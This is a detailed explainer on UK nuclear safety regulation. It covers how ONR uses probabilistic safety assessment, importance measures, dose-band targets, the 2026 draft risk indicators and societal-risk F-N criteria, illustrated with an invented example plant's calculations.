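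The PSA team also condenses each model into a "PSA on a page", which lists the most important initiating events, common cause failures, operator actions and accident sequences. Inspectors use these summaries to decide which systems to examine at a station. Like the incident analyses, the summaries come from the dutyholder's own model, so they cover only the risks included in that model.

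## Finding weak points that rule-based analysis misses

Design basis analysis (DBA) tests a plant against one fault at a time, allowing for one further failure and the worst permitted outage. This is a demanding check on the equipment it covers, but DBA does not combine the results for different faults, so it cannot show which weakness matters most to the plant as a whole.

### What the rules leave out

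Shared support systems are easy to miss because fault lists tend to follow the plant's main systems. Under ONR's inspectors' guide, *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), analysts should consider the loss of power, cooling water, compressed air or ventilation as a possible initiating fault, since one such loss can disable equipment in several places. In *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process* (2017), Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, all ONR staff, report that reactor vendors' fault lists tend to be incomplete when based on the most extreme failure of each system, and often omit common failures of support systems. They add that it is difficult to show that any of these failures is rarer than the design basis cut-off of 10⁻⁵ a year.

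DBA covers only some combinations of failures. For deterministic analysis, ONR accepts no claim that the probability of a common cause disabling a safety system is below 10⁻⁵. At that probability, a grid failure that occurs once in ten years would combine with such a failure at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, ten times the typical cut-off of 10⁻⁷ a year for fault sequences. For faults more frequent than about once in 1,000 years, ONR therefore looks for a second, different means of delivering each safety function. But when analysts test the second means of shutting down the reactor, for example, they may assume that the main cooling systems all work. The 2026 draft is more explicit about multiple failures, and under it ONR would expect DBA for faults with high consequences to include common cause failures and sequences with several failures, down to the same cut-off.

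The safety class of equipment determines how carefully engineers must design, build and test it, and Class 1 is the highest. In DBA the analyst may not assume that low-class equipment will help. The analyst must assume that it either stays as it was before the fault or works as designed, whichever makes the fault harder to control. Analysts also commonly assume that control room staff do nothing for the first 30 minutes and that staff elsewhere on the plant do nothing for the first hour. These assumptions suit a cautious test, but they hide how much the plant depends in practice on this equipment and these staff. In a PSA, ONR expects the analyst to include every system that staff would use after a fault, whatever its class.

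### A fuel supply that serves every generator

Suppose all three generators at the example plant draw on one fuel supply, which fails with probability 10⁻⁴ when needed. The model gains a cut set with only two members, the loss of the grid and the failure of the fuel supply. Its frequency is 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵ a year. The other cut sets still contribute 1.36 × 10⁻⁶, so the core damage frequency rises to 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The fuel supply is far more reliable than any of the generators, but the plant has no backup if it fails.

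Strictly applied, the design basis rules should also find this weakness, because no single failure may defeat the safety equipment and the second means of cooling should not depend on the same services as the main one. In practice, an analyst might miss it by defining the backup set as the generator alone and treating fuel as something that the site provides. Vendors have needed prompting on similar points. Jones and colleagues include passive single failures, such as those of non-return valves, among the subjects that needed explicit analysis. Even an analyst who found the shared supply through DBA would know that it broke a rule, but not that it accounted for most of the risk.

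The PSA also helps the owner to choose a remedy:

| Change | Core damage frequency per year | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Third identical main diesel on the same fuel supply | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| Backup generator half as likely to fail | 1.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% |
| Separate fuel supply for the backup generator | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 87% |

The frequency in the last row holds only if the two fuel supplies fail independently. If one fuel failure in ten came from a bad delivery that went into both tanks, the frequency would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

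### Three measures of importance

A real model has too many cut sets for anyone to find the weak points by reading them all. Analysts use importance measures instead, which show how much the total risk depends on one event in the model. ONR describes three main ones in TAG 116, and for the shared fuel supply they work out as follows:

- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the fraction of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing the event. Here it is 10⁻⁵ ÷ (1.14 × 10⁻⁵), or 0.88. Designers use it to find where better reliability would reduce the risk most.
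- **Risk increase factor** is the risk if the event were certain, divided by the present risk. Without fuel, every grid failure would lead to core damage, so the factor is 0.1 ÷ (1.14 × 10⁻⁵), or about 8,800. It identifies equipment that the owner cannot afford to let deteriorate.
- **Risk decrease factor** is the present risk divided by the risk if the event never happened. Here it is (1.14 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ (1.36 × 10⁻⁶), or about 8.4. It gives the most that a perfect remedy could achieve.

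The same calculations for other events give a ranking:

| Event | Fussell-Vesely | Risk increase factor | Risk decrease factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fuel supply fails | 0.88 | 8,800 | 8.4 |
| Backup generator fails | 0.12 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Both main diesels fail from a shared cause | 0.09 | 89 | 1.1 |
| One main diesel fails independently | 0.03 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The Fussell-Vesely values add up to more than 1 because one cut set can contain several of these events. The risk decrease factor equals 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell-Vesely), so it ranks events in the same order as Fussell-Vesely. ONR notes that the factor seldom adds insight.

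Ranking components by risk increase factor can give a different order. If the owner made the shared fuel supply ten times more reliable, its Fussell-Vesely importance would fall from 0.88 to 0.42, but its risk increase factor would rise from 8,800 to about 42,000. A component can therefore have a low Fussell-Vesely importance because it is very reliable, and still need looking after by staff.

Artificial limits in the model can distort all these measures. Suppose the analyst had used 10⁻⁴ for the fuel supply only because an engineering rule allowed no better claim. A second tank would then appear to bring no benefit, however much it improved the supply. ONR says dutyholders should not use such a limit to justify rejecting an improvement.

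### The one-tenth guideline

ONR also has a rough test of whether a plant's risks are balanced, and its 2014 principles include two forms of it. Under principle FA.10, on the need for PSA, ONR gives a tenth or more of the total risk as an example of a disproportionate contribution from one class of accident or feature of the plant. In the text on radiation doses to people off the site, ONR compares the frequency of each class of accident with a tenth of the target for each dose band. The target has two levels, the basic safety level (BSL) and the basic safety objective, and ONR explains in TAG 116 that the test uses the BSL. For doses above 1 sievert the BSL is 10⁻⁴ a year, so the test compares each class with 10⁻⁵ a year. Using the objective would make the test 100 times stricter.

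The two forms can give different answers. Suppose one in ten core damage accidents at the example plant led to a dose above 1 sievert. Failures of the shared fuel supply would then cause such doses at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, which is 88% of the total frequency of such doses but only 1% of the BSL.

The opposite result, in which a class of accident contributes more than a tenth of the BSL but less than a tenth of the total, is possible only at a plant whose total is above the BSL. This fits ONR's view that the comparison with the BSL is most relevant to older facilities, which can present higher risks than new ones. Inspectors should pay extra attention to any older facility where one class of accident exceeds a tenth of the BSL, because the facility's risks may be poorly controlled.

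Neither form is a limit. According to ONR, a facility typically has about ten classes of accident, such as electrical faults. If there are exactly ten, their average share is a tenth, so at least one class at every plant must reach a tenth. The shares also depend on how the analyst defines the classes. Splitting electrical faults into five groups could bring each one below a tenth without any change to the plant. In ONR's example chart of the risk that an advanced gas-cooled reactor fails to shut down, some groups of faults contribute 2% each and another contributes 23%. ONR wants inspectors to concentrate on the large contributors, look for practicable ways to reduce them, and ask the dutyholder to justify a design that seems unbalanced.

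The wording of draft principle PSA.1 is therefore close to what ONR already tells inspectors. Under the draft principle, the dutyholder should identify, understand and justify a disproportionate contributor. The draft text on off-site doses, now called Risk Indicator 8, no longer mentions a tenth.

### Why equal shares are not the aim

An owner could make the example plant's risks more balanced by neglecting the backup generator. If its failure probability rose from 0.01 to about 0.07, generator failures would contribute as much to the core damage frequency as the fuel supply. The fuel supply's share would fall from 88% to 50%, but the total frequency would rise from 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

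Improving safety can also make the shares less equal, and so the plant less balanced. If the backup generator had a separate fuel supply, the plant's risk would be almost eight times lower, but 92% of the remaining risk would come from cut sets made up of the grid and generator failures alone.

A dominant contributor still deserves attention because the total depends heavily on one estimate. If the shared fuel supply failed with probability 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the core damage frequency would be about 10⁻⁴ a year, nearly nine times the original result. A tenfold error for the backup generator would only double the frequency. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, which ONR quotes, therefore apply the idea of balance to contributions that are significantly uncertain as well as to those that are disproportionately large. A large share is a reason to check the evidence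 behind the estimate and to look for improvements, but the law requires the owner to make them only if they are reasonably practicable.

### Weak points found at real plants

PSA is most useful to designers before they fix the layout. In 1992, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then responsible for nuclear regulation, described PSA in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* as "the final step in the accident analysis process". The designers of Heysham 2 and Torness had already used it at an earlier stage, which led to better separation and segregation of equipment and made both stations more resilient to hazards. ONR defines segregation as keeping equipment apart by distance or a barrier, such as a fire barrier between diesel generators.

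The earlier example of fires in the main diesel rooms illustrates the benefit of segregation. With each fire confined to one room, and ignoring the shared fuel supply, the frequency of core damage from fire was 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Without a barrier, if every fire destroyed both diesels, only the backup generator would be left, and the frequency would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴ a year. The barrier reduces this risk by a factor of 50. ONR gives no comparable figure for Heysham 2 or Torness.

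At the unnamed plant nearing closure, the fuel handling cranes became a weak point because their use had changed. The dutyholder compared the risk from the cranes with the time and cost of improvements and concluded that the risk was not as low as reasonably practicable. After modifying the cranes, it could argue that it had met the legal standard.

DBA can be insensitive to a change in how often a fault occurs. Suppose a crane drops one load in every 100,000 lifts. At 200 lifts a year it would drop a load once in 500 years on average, and at 2,000 lifts a year once in 50 years. Drops become ten times more frequent, but the same dose levels apply because both frequencies fall in the highest design basis band, for faults more frequent than once in 1,000 years.

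Dutyholders assign safety classes to equipment mainly by deterministic rules, but ONR also wants them to review the class if the PSA shows that a system with a low class, or none, matters to the risk. A higher class could bring better installation, maintenance and testing. For the example plant's fuel supply, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is within the range that ONR broadly expects of Class 1 equipment. If the site had treated the supply as an ordinary Class 3 service, the expected range would be 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. Even a failure probability of 10⁻² would give a core damage frequency of about 10⁻³ a year.

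Deterministic rules can lead to the same kind of change. Jones and colleagues report that the UK requirement for diverse safety systems led vendors to upgrade some of those systems to Class 2, even though PSA had already influenced the designs.

If a Class 1 system appears to contribute little to the risk, an inspector may ask whether the dutyholder is putting its effort in the right place. A low Fussell-Vesely value is weak evidence of misplaced effort, because the system's Class 1 design and maintenance may be keeping its contribution low. ONR suggests sensitivity studies that show the risk if the system were unavailable or ten times less reliable.

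## Comparing the results with the regulator's risk levels

Importance measures rank the contributors to a plant's risk but do not show whether the total is high or low. Inspectors judge the total by comparing the results with the numerical targets in the 2014 principles. Targets 1 to 3 cover radiation doses in normal operation, Target 4 covers design basis faults, and Targets 5 to 8 cover the risk that accidents pose to individuals. Target 9 covers accidents that could kill 100 or more people.

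Each target has a basic safety level (BSL), which a new facility should at least meet, and a lower basic safety objective (BSO). Two of the BSLs for normal operation are legal dose limits, but those for accidents are ONR policy. If an existing facility exceeds a BSL, inspectors should assume that further improvements are very likely to be practicable, and should consider shutting the facility down or restricting it. The owner may keep operating the facility only if no reasonable measure would reduce the risk in the short term, and inspectors should then ask for a plan to reduce it later. Once a facility meets the BSO, inspectors need not seek further improvements, but the owner must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

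### Who and what each target covers

| Target | Person at risk | Quantity | Accidents included | BSL per year | BSO per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Anyone on the site | Risk of death | All accidents on the site | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | Anyone on the site | Accident frequency, by dose | Any single accident at a facility | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | Anyone off the site | Risk of death | All accidents on the site | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
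| 8 | Anyone off the site | Accident frequency, by dose | All accidents at one facility | 1 to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ |

The BSL of Target 5 allows for the radiation that workers receive in normal operation. UK risk policy sets the limit of tolerable risk for a worker at a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance of death a year. ONR assumes a 4% chance of death per 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), so a worker who receives the legal maximum of 20 mSv a year already has a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁴. That leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for accidents, and the BSL is half of this because workers' risks are difficult to estimate. A dutyholder whose staff receive much lower doses may argue for a different split between normal operation and accidents.

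Target 6 has four dose bands: 2–20, 20–200, 200–2,000 and over 2,000 mSv. The BSL is 0.1 a year in the lowest band and falls tenfold with each higher band. The BSO is a hundredth of the BSL in each band. In 2006 the regulator meant these figures to apply to the total frequency of accidents in each band, but it later found this almost ten times more demanding than its other guidance.

Target 6 also prevents a dutyholder from relying on a room usually being empty. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and would give a fatal dose of over 2,000 mSv to anyone in a certain room, and one worker is in that room 1% of the time. The fault adds only 10⁻⁵ a year to that worker's risk of death, a tenth of the Target 5 BSL. But its frequency of 10⁻³ a year is ten times the Target 6 BSL, so the dutyholder has to look for ways to prevent the fault.

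The Level of PSA needed depends on the target. No particular Level is necessary for Targets 5 and 6. ONR notes in TAG 116 that radiation protection specialists usually assess these targets and that PSA is only one input. Some dutyholders use a Level 1 result alone for Target 5, assuming that every core damage accident kills the worker. The example plant would have met the BSO on this basis when its core damage frequency was 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, but not after the analyst added common cause failure, which raised the figure to 1.36 × 10⁻⁶. Using a Level 1 result alone leaves out accidents that could kill a worker without damaging the core.

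A full comparison with Target 7 requires a Level 3 PSA for every relevant facility on the site. ONR expects a Level 3 PSA for complex new plants, but most owners of existing ones make cautious estimates or present results for Target 8 instead. Target 8 also depends on off-site doses, which a Level 3 PSA provides. For the advanced gas-cooled reactors, analysts calculate the doses separately and assign a dose band to each sequence in the event tree, so a single tree roughly covers all three Levels.

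### The Target 8 staircase

Target 8 is usually the main target for accident risk, because most safety cases concern one facility and barely change the risk from the whole site. Its levels have not changed since 1992. On a graph of frequency against dose, the BSL and BSO each form a descending staircase.

| Dose to a person off the site | BSL per year | BSO per year | Likely consequences off the site |
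|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 mSv | 1 | 10⁻² | Extra radiation surveys, possibly advice about local food |
| 1–10 mSv | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | Food restrictions, possibly sheltering or iodine tablets very close to the site |
| 10–100 mSv | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | Food restrictions for many kilometres, sheltering or iodine tablets, possibly evacuation next to the site |
| 100–1,000 mSv | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | Extensive food restrictions, evacuation of people nearby |
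| Over 1,000 mSv | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | Possible prompt deaths from radiation |

The analyst calculates the dose for a hypothetical person at the nearest place where people spend much of the day, or one kilometre from the facility if that is nearer. If the dose would be higher further away, the analyst uses the point where it is highest. The analyst also assumes that the person stays directly downwind throughout the release, which ONR acknowledges is a cautious assumption in an otherwise best-estimate analysis.

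The size of that caution follows from how ONR relates Target 8 to the risk of death. The calculation assumes a facility exactly at the BSL in every band and a 5% chance of death per 1,000 mSv for the public. At the top of the 1–10 mSv band, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and the other three bands below 1,000 mSv give the same figure. Treating any higher dose as fatal adds 10⁻⁴, for a total of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Allowing for weather, and for the wind blowing towards any one house only part of the time, reduces the risk to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, though the main text of the same document gives about 10⁻⁵. Five to ten such facilities, all affecting the same person, would therefore reach the Target 7 BSL of 10⁻⁴ a year.

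### The example plant on the staircase

With one fuel supply for all three generators, the example plant has a core damage frequency of 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The example again assumes that one core damage accident in ten gives an off-site dose above 1,000 mSv, and that the containment keeps the dose from the others between 1 and 10 mSv. The frequency in the 1–10 mSv band is then about 10⁻⁵ a year, roughly 100 times below the BSO for that band. In the highest band it is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ a year, just above the BSO of 10⁻⁶ and almost 90 times below the BSL.

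An inspector looking for improvements would start with the fuel supply, which accounts for 88% of the risk. If the owner eliminated the fuel supply fault, the plant would be well below the BSO. However, the plant also has cranes that handle spent fuel. Suppose that accidents involving these cranes give doses above 1,000 mSv with a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

| Accidents counted | Frequency of doses over 1,000 mSv, per year | Compared with the BSO of 10⁻⁶ |
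|---|---|---|
| Reactor, with the shared fuel fault | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | Just above |
| Reactor, without the shared fuel fault | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | Below |
| Fuel handling | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | Below |
| Fuel handling and reactor, without the shared fuel fault | 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ | Just above |

Dutyholders sometimes plot the reactor and the fuel route as separate points on the staircase. Here both points would be below the BSO even though the facility as a whole is above it. ONR tells inspectors to add such risks together before comparing them with the target, because a dutyholder could otherwise bring any facility below the BSO by dividing it into enough parts.

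The total is only 4% above the BSO, which means little given the uncertainty in the estimates. Fuel handling now accounts for 87% of the frequency, so the cranes are the next place to look for improvements.

Adding results together also requires analysts to have been equally cautious in each part. If the fuel-handling result was ten times too high because the analyst assumed that every dropped load would break all the fuel in it, the true total would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. ONR refers inspectors to an International Atomic Energy Agency publication on how to combine risks.

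The staircase can also exaggerate small differences. If a new calculation reduced the dose from the worst reactor accidents from 1,100 to 900 mSv, the frequency of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ would move into the next band down, where the BSO is ten times higher. The frequency would go from just above the BSO to about a ninth of it, though the accidents would be nearly as harmful. ONR wants inspectors to pay more attention to uncertainty and conservatism when a result is just outside a band.

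The levels for Targets 5 to 8 also assume a full-scope PSA, and inspectors should adjust them for a narrower one. ONR gives no formula for this, but an inspector who thought a model covered half of the risk might compare its result with 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶.

A plant can be above the BSO for one target and well below it for another. If wind and weather reduce the example plant's risk by the same factor of 15 as in ONR's calculation, a fatal-dose frequency of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ a year corresponds to an annual risk of death of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ for someone living nearby, which is about a thirteenth of the Target 7 BSO.

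### Why core damage and large release frequencies do not fit

Many regulators abroad use a target of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for core damage, and 10⁻⁶ is typical for large releases. Vendors who design for those markets present their results in the same terms, but a comparison with these figures cannot replace one with the UK targets.

The core damage frequency does not measure doses. If only one core damage accident in 100 at the example plant gave a dose of more than 1,000 mSv off the site, the frequency in the highest dose band would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, well below the BSO. Without a containment, every core damage accident might give such a dose, and the frequency in that band would be 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ a year, more than 11 times the BSO, although the core damage frequency would be the same. The core damage frequency also excludes accidents in the fuel route and releases of radioactive coolant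 from an undamaged core.

A large release frequency is closer to what the UK targets measure, and its typical target of 10⁻⁶ a year happens to equal the BSO in the highest band of Target 8. But the dose from a release also depends on the weather and how far away people live. Suppose a plant has a large release frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, twice the typical target. If each release gave a dose of 1,500 mSv at the nearest house, the plant would also be above the Target 8 BSO. If the nearest house were further away and the dose were 500 mSv, the BSO would be 10⁻⁵ a year and the plant would be well below it. Some dutyholders calculate a large early release frequency, which counts only accidents that develop too fast for people to shelter or evacuate. It therefore leaves out slower releases that Target 8 includes.

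ONR still considers these figures useful for comparison with other assessments. A low core damage frequency is also good evidence of effective accident prevention. The Target 8 result can hide poor prevention if a strong containment makes up for an unreliable cooling system.

### Risk indicators in the 2026 draft

The 2026 draft replaces targets with risk indicators and BSOs with regulatory focus levels (RFLs), but keeps the term BSL. ONR merges Targets 5 and 7 into Risk Indicator 5, which covers people on and off the site. The other indicators keep their old numbers, so there is no Risk Indicator 7.

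The merger is simple because the two targets have the same values. In the 2014 edition, ONR called the match between the BSLs "purely coincidental". The tolerable limit for workers is ten times higher than for the public, but the risk from normal operation takes up most of it. The merged indicator no longer shows that difference, and the accompanying text does not mention that the limit could be split differently between normal operation and accidents. The old targets also referred to accidents "at the site", and ONR called in the 2014 text for adding up the risks from all the site's facilities. The draft of Indicator 5 omits both points. Unless ONR restores them in the final version or in its guides, a dutyholder could argue for comparing each facility with the indicator separately.

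The accident frequencies in Indicators 5, 6 and 8 are the same as in 2014. The changes that ONR lists are all to radiation doses:

| Risk indicator | What it covers | BSO in 2014 | RFL in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annual dose in normal operation, employees who do not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| 3 | Annual dose in normal operation, people off the site | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
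| 4 | Dose from a design basis fault, people on the site | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| 4 | Dose from a design basis fault, people off the site | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

For employees, ONR cites the official code of practice on radiation, under which employers should make annual doses above 1 mSv unlikely. For the public, it cites the doses that people could receive around nuclear sites and how accurately those doses can be measured. ONR does not separately explain the new values for design basis faults. In 2014 it set the values for these faults close to the levels for normal operation, and in the draft the two are the same.

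The new off-site value of 0.1 mSv is hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of an RFL. ONR defines the RFL as the boundary of the "broadly acceptable" region, which for members of the public is a risk of death of 10⁻⁶ a year. At a 5% chance of death per 1,000 mSv, the old value of 0.02 mSv corresponds to a risk of 10⁻⁶, and the new one to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The 2014 BSO for radiation workers had a similar mismatch, corresponding to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The draft RFLs for normal doses therefore reflect a judgement about where inspectors' time is well spent more than a fixed level of risk.

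The Indicator 8 table is unchanged, but the draft risk framework no longer specifies the hypothetical person's distance from the facility or position downwind. It states only that the assumed location is critical to the analysis. The same frequency levels could therefore be easier or harder to meet, depending on what ONR puts in its technical guides.

Dutyholders should also have their own risk measures, which need not match the indicators. Inspectors should use these measures where possible to avoid asking for extra analysis. This may help vendors that have core damage and large release results. However, ONR still wants a comparison with the accident indicators where a PSA is good and broad enough to support one.

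The indicators apply to annual averages, so the draft includes a separate principle, RF.2, for unusual periods of higher risk. Suppose the example plant, with the shared fuel fault eliminated, had to operate for a month without its backup generator during an unplanned modification. The frequency of reactor accidents giving more than 1,000 mSv would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year during that month, 14 times the RFL, but the average over the year would be only 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Under RF.2 the owner could not justify the work by that average alone or the short duration alone. It would also have to show suitable controls, a way to recover if something went wrong, and a means of monitoring the plant.

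### From "need not" to "should not"

Under the 2014 principles, inspectors "need not" seek further improvements when a risk is below the BSO. Under the draft, they "should not" do so when the risk is below the RFL and the estimate is credible, so they would then lose the discretion to ask.

Without the shared fuel fault or the fuel-handling risk, the example plant's frequency in the highest band is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If an inspector noticed that a cheap change to the backup generator's starting procedure would halve this frequency, the inspector could raise it under the 2014 wording but should not press for it under the draft. Under either version, the law would require the owner to make the change if it was reasonably practicable, but under the draft ONR would not normally check whether the owner had considered it.

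ONR argues that risks below the RFL are too low to justify regulatory attention, even where they could technically be reduced further. Spending time on such a plant leaves less time for one close to a BSL. The practical effect may also be modest, because the 2014 edition already describes pursuing improvements below the BSO as a poor use of the regulator's resources.

The new wording puts more weight on the estimate itself. Inspectors may still examine the level of risk and the arguments behind it, so a disagreement about a possible improvement could become one about whether the PSA is credible. If the example plant's owner left fuel handling out of its model, the result would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 1.04 × 10⁻⁶, and an inspector who missed the omission would have no reason to ask about the cranes. A firmer threshold also gives dutyholders more reason to refine a figure slightly above it.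 In 2014 ONR warned inspectors not to be drawn into such arguments, but the draft risk framework does not repeat the warning.

In September 2025, ONR planned to publish the new principles in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025), but by that summer it had only reached the consultation. It promised to publish a response to the comments (ONR, 2026), but had not done so by 5 December. Further changes to the risk framework depend on the government's expert panel, and the government is running late on related work, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). At the end of September, the clarifications that departments had promised on definitions of risk were more than 90 days overdue.

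## Accidents that could kill a hundred people or more

Targets 5 to 8 concern the risk or dose to one person, so they don't depend on how many people an accident would harm. Suppose each of the 1,000 people living near a plant has a one in a million chance a year of dying in an accident there. If each accident kills one person, there will be a fatal accident about once in 1,000 years. If each accident kills all 1,000, there will be one about once in a million years. The individual risk and the expected number of deaths a year are the same in both cases.

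*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE's account of how it decides which risks are tolerable, explains why accidents that kill many people need separate treatment. Such an accident can provoke a political response and destroy trust in the operator, the regulator and the government, even if the precautions were very good and the accident was very unlikely. HSE calls the concern about many deaths in a single event "societal risk". For use with PSA, ONR defines societal risk in a form that analysts can calculate, as the risk that an accident at a single major industrial activity kills at least a specified number of people.

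### F-N curves and the 50-death criterion

An F-N curve plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The curve never rises as N increases, because an accident that kills 1,000 people also counts as one that kills 100 or more.

The example plant, whose generators all share one fuel supply, has a large release frequency of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The number of deaths depends on the weather. The death counts below are invented, and they leave out fuel-handling accidents and anyone whose dose is below 0.1 mSv.

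| Weather during the release | Share of the time | Deaths (N) | Frequency of N or more deaths, per year (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind blowing out to sea | 50% | 10 | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wind blowing over farmland | 30% | 85 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Wind blowing over a town | 15% | 400 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rain over a city | 5% | 3,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last two columns give the curve. A release kills about 240 people on average, but more than 60% of the expected deaths come from releases in the rarest weather.

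A regulator needs a line to compare such a curve with. HSE gives one point on that line by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on a political judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE had studied the installations, Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

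HSE refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend the criterion to other numbers of deaths. A common choice is a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so that the tolerable frequency falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold:

tolerable frequency = (50 ÷ 5,000) ÷ N = 0.01 ÷ N

This gives 10⁻⁴ a year for 100 or more deaths and 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 or more. A steeper line reflects a stronger aversion to large accidents. A slope of −2 would lower the frequency for 100 or more deaths to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* notes that regulators' criteria vary widely.

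### Where Target 9 comes from

ONR's Target 9 covers the total frequency of accidents at a site that cause 100 or more deaths, "either immediate or eventual". The BSL is 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times stricter than the extended HSE line, and the BSO is 10⁻⁷ a year. The real difference between the BSL and the HSE line is more than tenfold, because Target 9 also counts deaths from cancers that appear decades later, whereas most victims of a chemical accident would die quickly from fire, explosion or toxic gas.

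The 1992 principles used a different test, based on the release of set quantities of two radioactive substances. The regulator had chosen the quantities based on the number of cancer deaths they might cause. But ONR records that the link between releases and deaths caused problems, and that nobody found a satisfactory equivalent for sites where other substances mattered more. For the 2006 edition, the regulator considered a test based on how far an accident would extend the emergency planning area, but could not support it technically. It chose a test based on the number of deaths, after commissioning the Health Protection Agency to research specific UK sites.

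ONR justifies the BSL with Michael Barnes's 1990 report on the public inquiry into an earlier plan for Hinkley Point C. Barnes concluded that an event causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. The BSO is a hundredth of the BSL, as in Targets 5 to 8, and ONR does not derive it separately. The target is meant to help inspectors decide whether a more detailed analysis is worthwhile.

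Risk Indicator 9 in the ONR draft keeps both values, but the accompanying text is much shorter and omits two limits that the 2014 edition sets on the calculation. Under that edition, analysts should count deaths only in the UK and only over 100 years. A release that drifted across the Channel could therefore kill many people who would not count towards Target 9. If ONR does not restore these limits in its guides, dutyholders could calculate quite different numbers for the same accident.

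### From a release to a number of deaths

A Level 3 PSA takes the release categories from Level 2 and estimates the deaths from each. ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), a guide for inspectors, describes the main steps:

1. Analysts define the source term, including the chemical form and particle size of the material, how long the release lasts, and how high and hot it is.
2. A dispersion model calculates where the material goes and how much settles on the ground. Analysts run it with many samples of weather recorded near the site.
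3. They combine the results with data on population, diet and farming to estimate doses from the air, the ground and food. They may allow for sheltering, evacuation and food bans if the safety case justifies them.
4. They estimate early and delayed deaths by different methods. Early deaths follow high doses received in a short time, and a whole-body dose above several grays, the unit of absorbed dose, is usually fatal. For delayed deaths, mainly from cancer, they multiply the dose by a risk factor, currently 5.5% per 1,000 mSv for the whole population.

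The standard British dispersion model, R-91, dates from 1979 and is reliable from about 100 metres to several tens of kilometres. It assumes that the weather at the site applies along the whole path of the release. This assumption is adequate for the nearest house, but many of the deaths that count towards Target 9 may occur much further away.

ONR gives illustrative uncertainties for two accidents, each involving a single radioactive substance. A value of 10 means the true figure could plausibly be ten times higher or lower.

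| Step | Iodine from a reactor after a large pipe break | Plutonium from a fire at a reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Source term | 5–50 | 10–1,000 |
| Dispersion | 10 | 20 |
| Transfer into food | 2–20 | 2–20 |
| Risk of death per unit of dose | 3 | 2 |

Treating these four values as independent error factors gives a combined factor of between about 20 and 260 for the reactor accident. These figures are for the risk to an individual. The uncertainty in the total number of deaths may be smaller, because material that misses one town can land on another. Even so, if the calculated total is 100 deaths, the true total might be 10 or 1,000.

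Analysts must also decide how to count a release that would kill more than 100 people only in some weather. ONR describes two methods. The first counts the release's full frequency if at least half of the weather samples give more than 100 deaths, and otherwise counts none of it. At the example plant only 20% of the samples do, so the result is zero. The second method counts only the share of the frequency that comes from those samples, which gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, about twice the BSO.

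The second method is more precise but can mislead when most outcomes are just below the threshold. In ONR's example, the distributions of deaths for two accidents peak at 60 and 70. The accidents are almost equally bad, but the frequency of more than 100 deaths is more than ten times higher for one than for the other. ONR therefore tells inspectors not to overlook an accident that would kill 99 people.

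### Adding up tiny doses

Collective dose is the average dose multiplied by the number of people who receive it. For the release over farmland, the deaths might be made up as follows, using the 5% risk factor behind ONR's targets:

| Group | People | Average dose | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest villages | 2,000 | 100 mSv | 200 | 10 |
| Nearby towns | 200,000 | 3 mSv | 600 | 30 |
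| Rest of the region | 3 million | 0.3 mSv | 900 | 45 |
| Rest of the UK | 60 million | 0.02 mSv | 1,200 | 60 |

The first three groups account for the 85 deaths in the earlier table. Adding the fourth raises the total to 145, although each person in that group receives only about three days' worth of natural background radiation, an added risk of one in a million.

Including this group takes the farmland release over the threshold. The frequency of 100 or more deaths rises from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Under the 50% rule, it rises from zero to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ a year, because the release now causes more than 100 deaths in half of the weather conditions.

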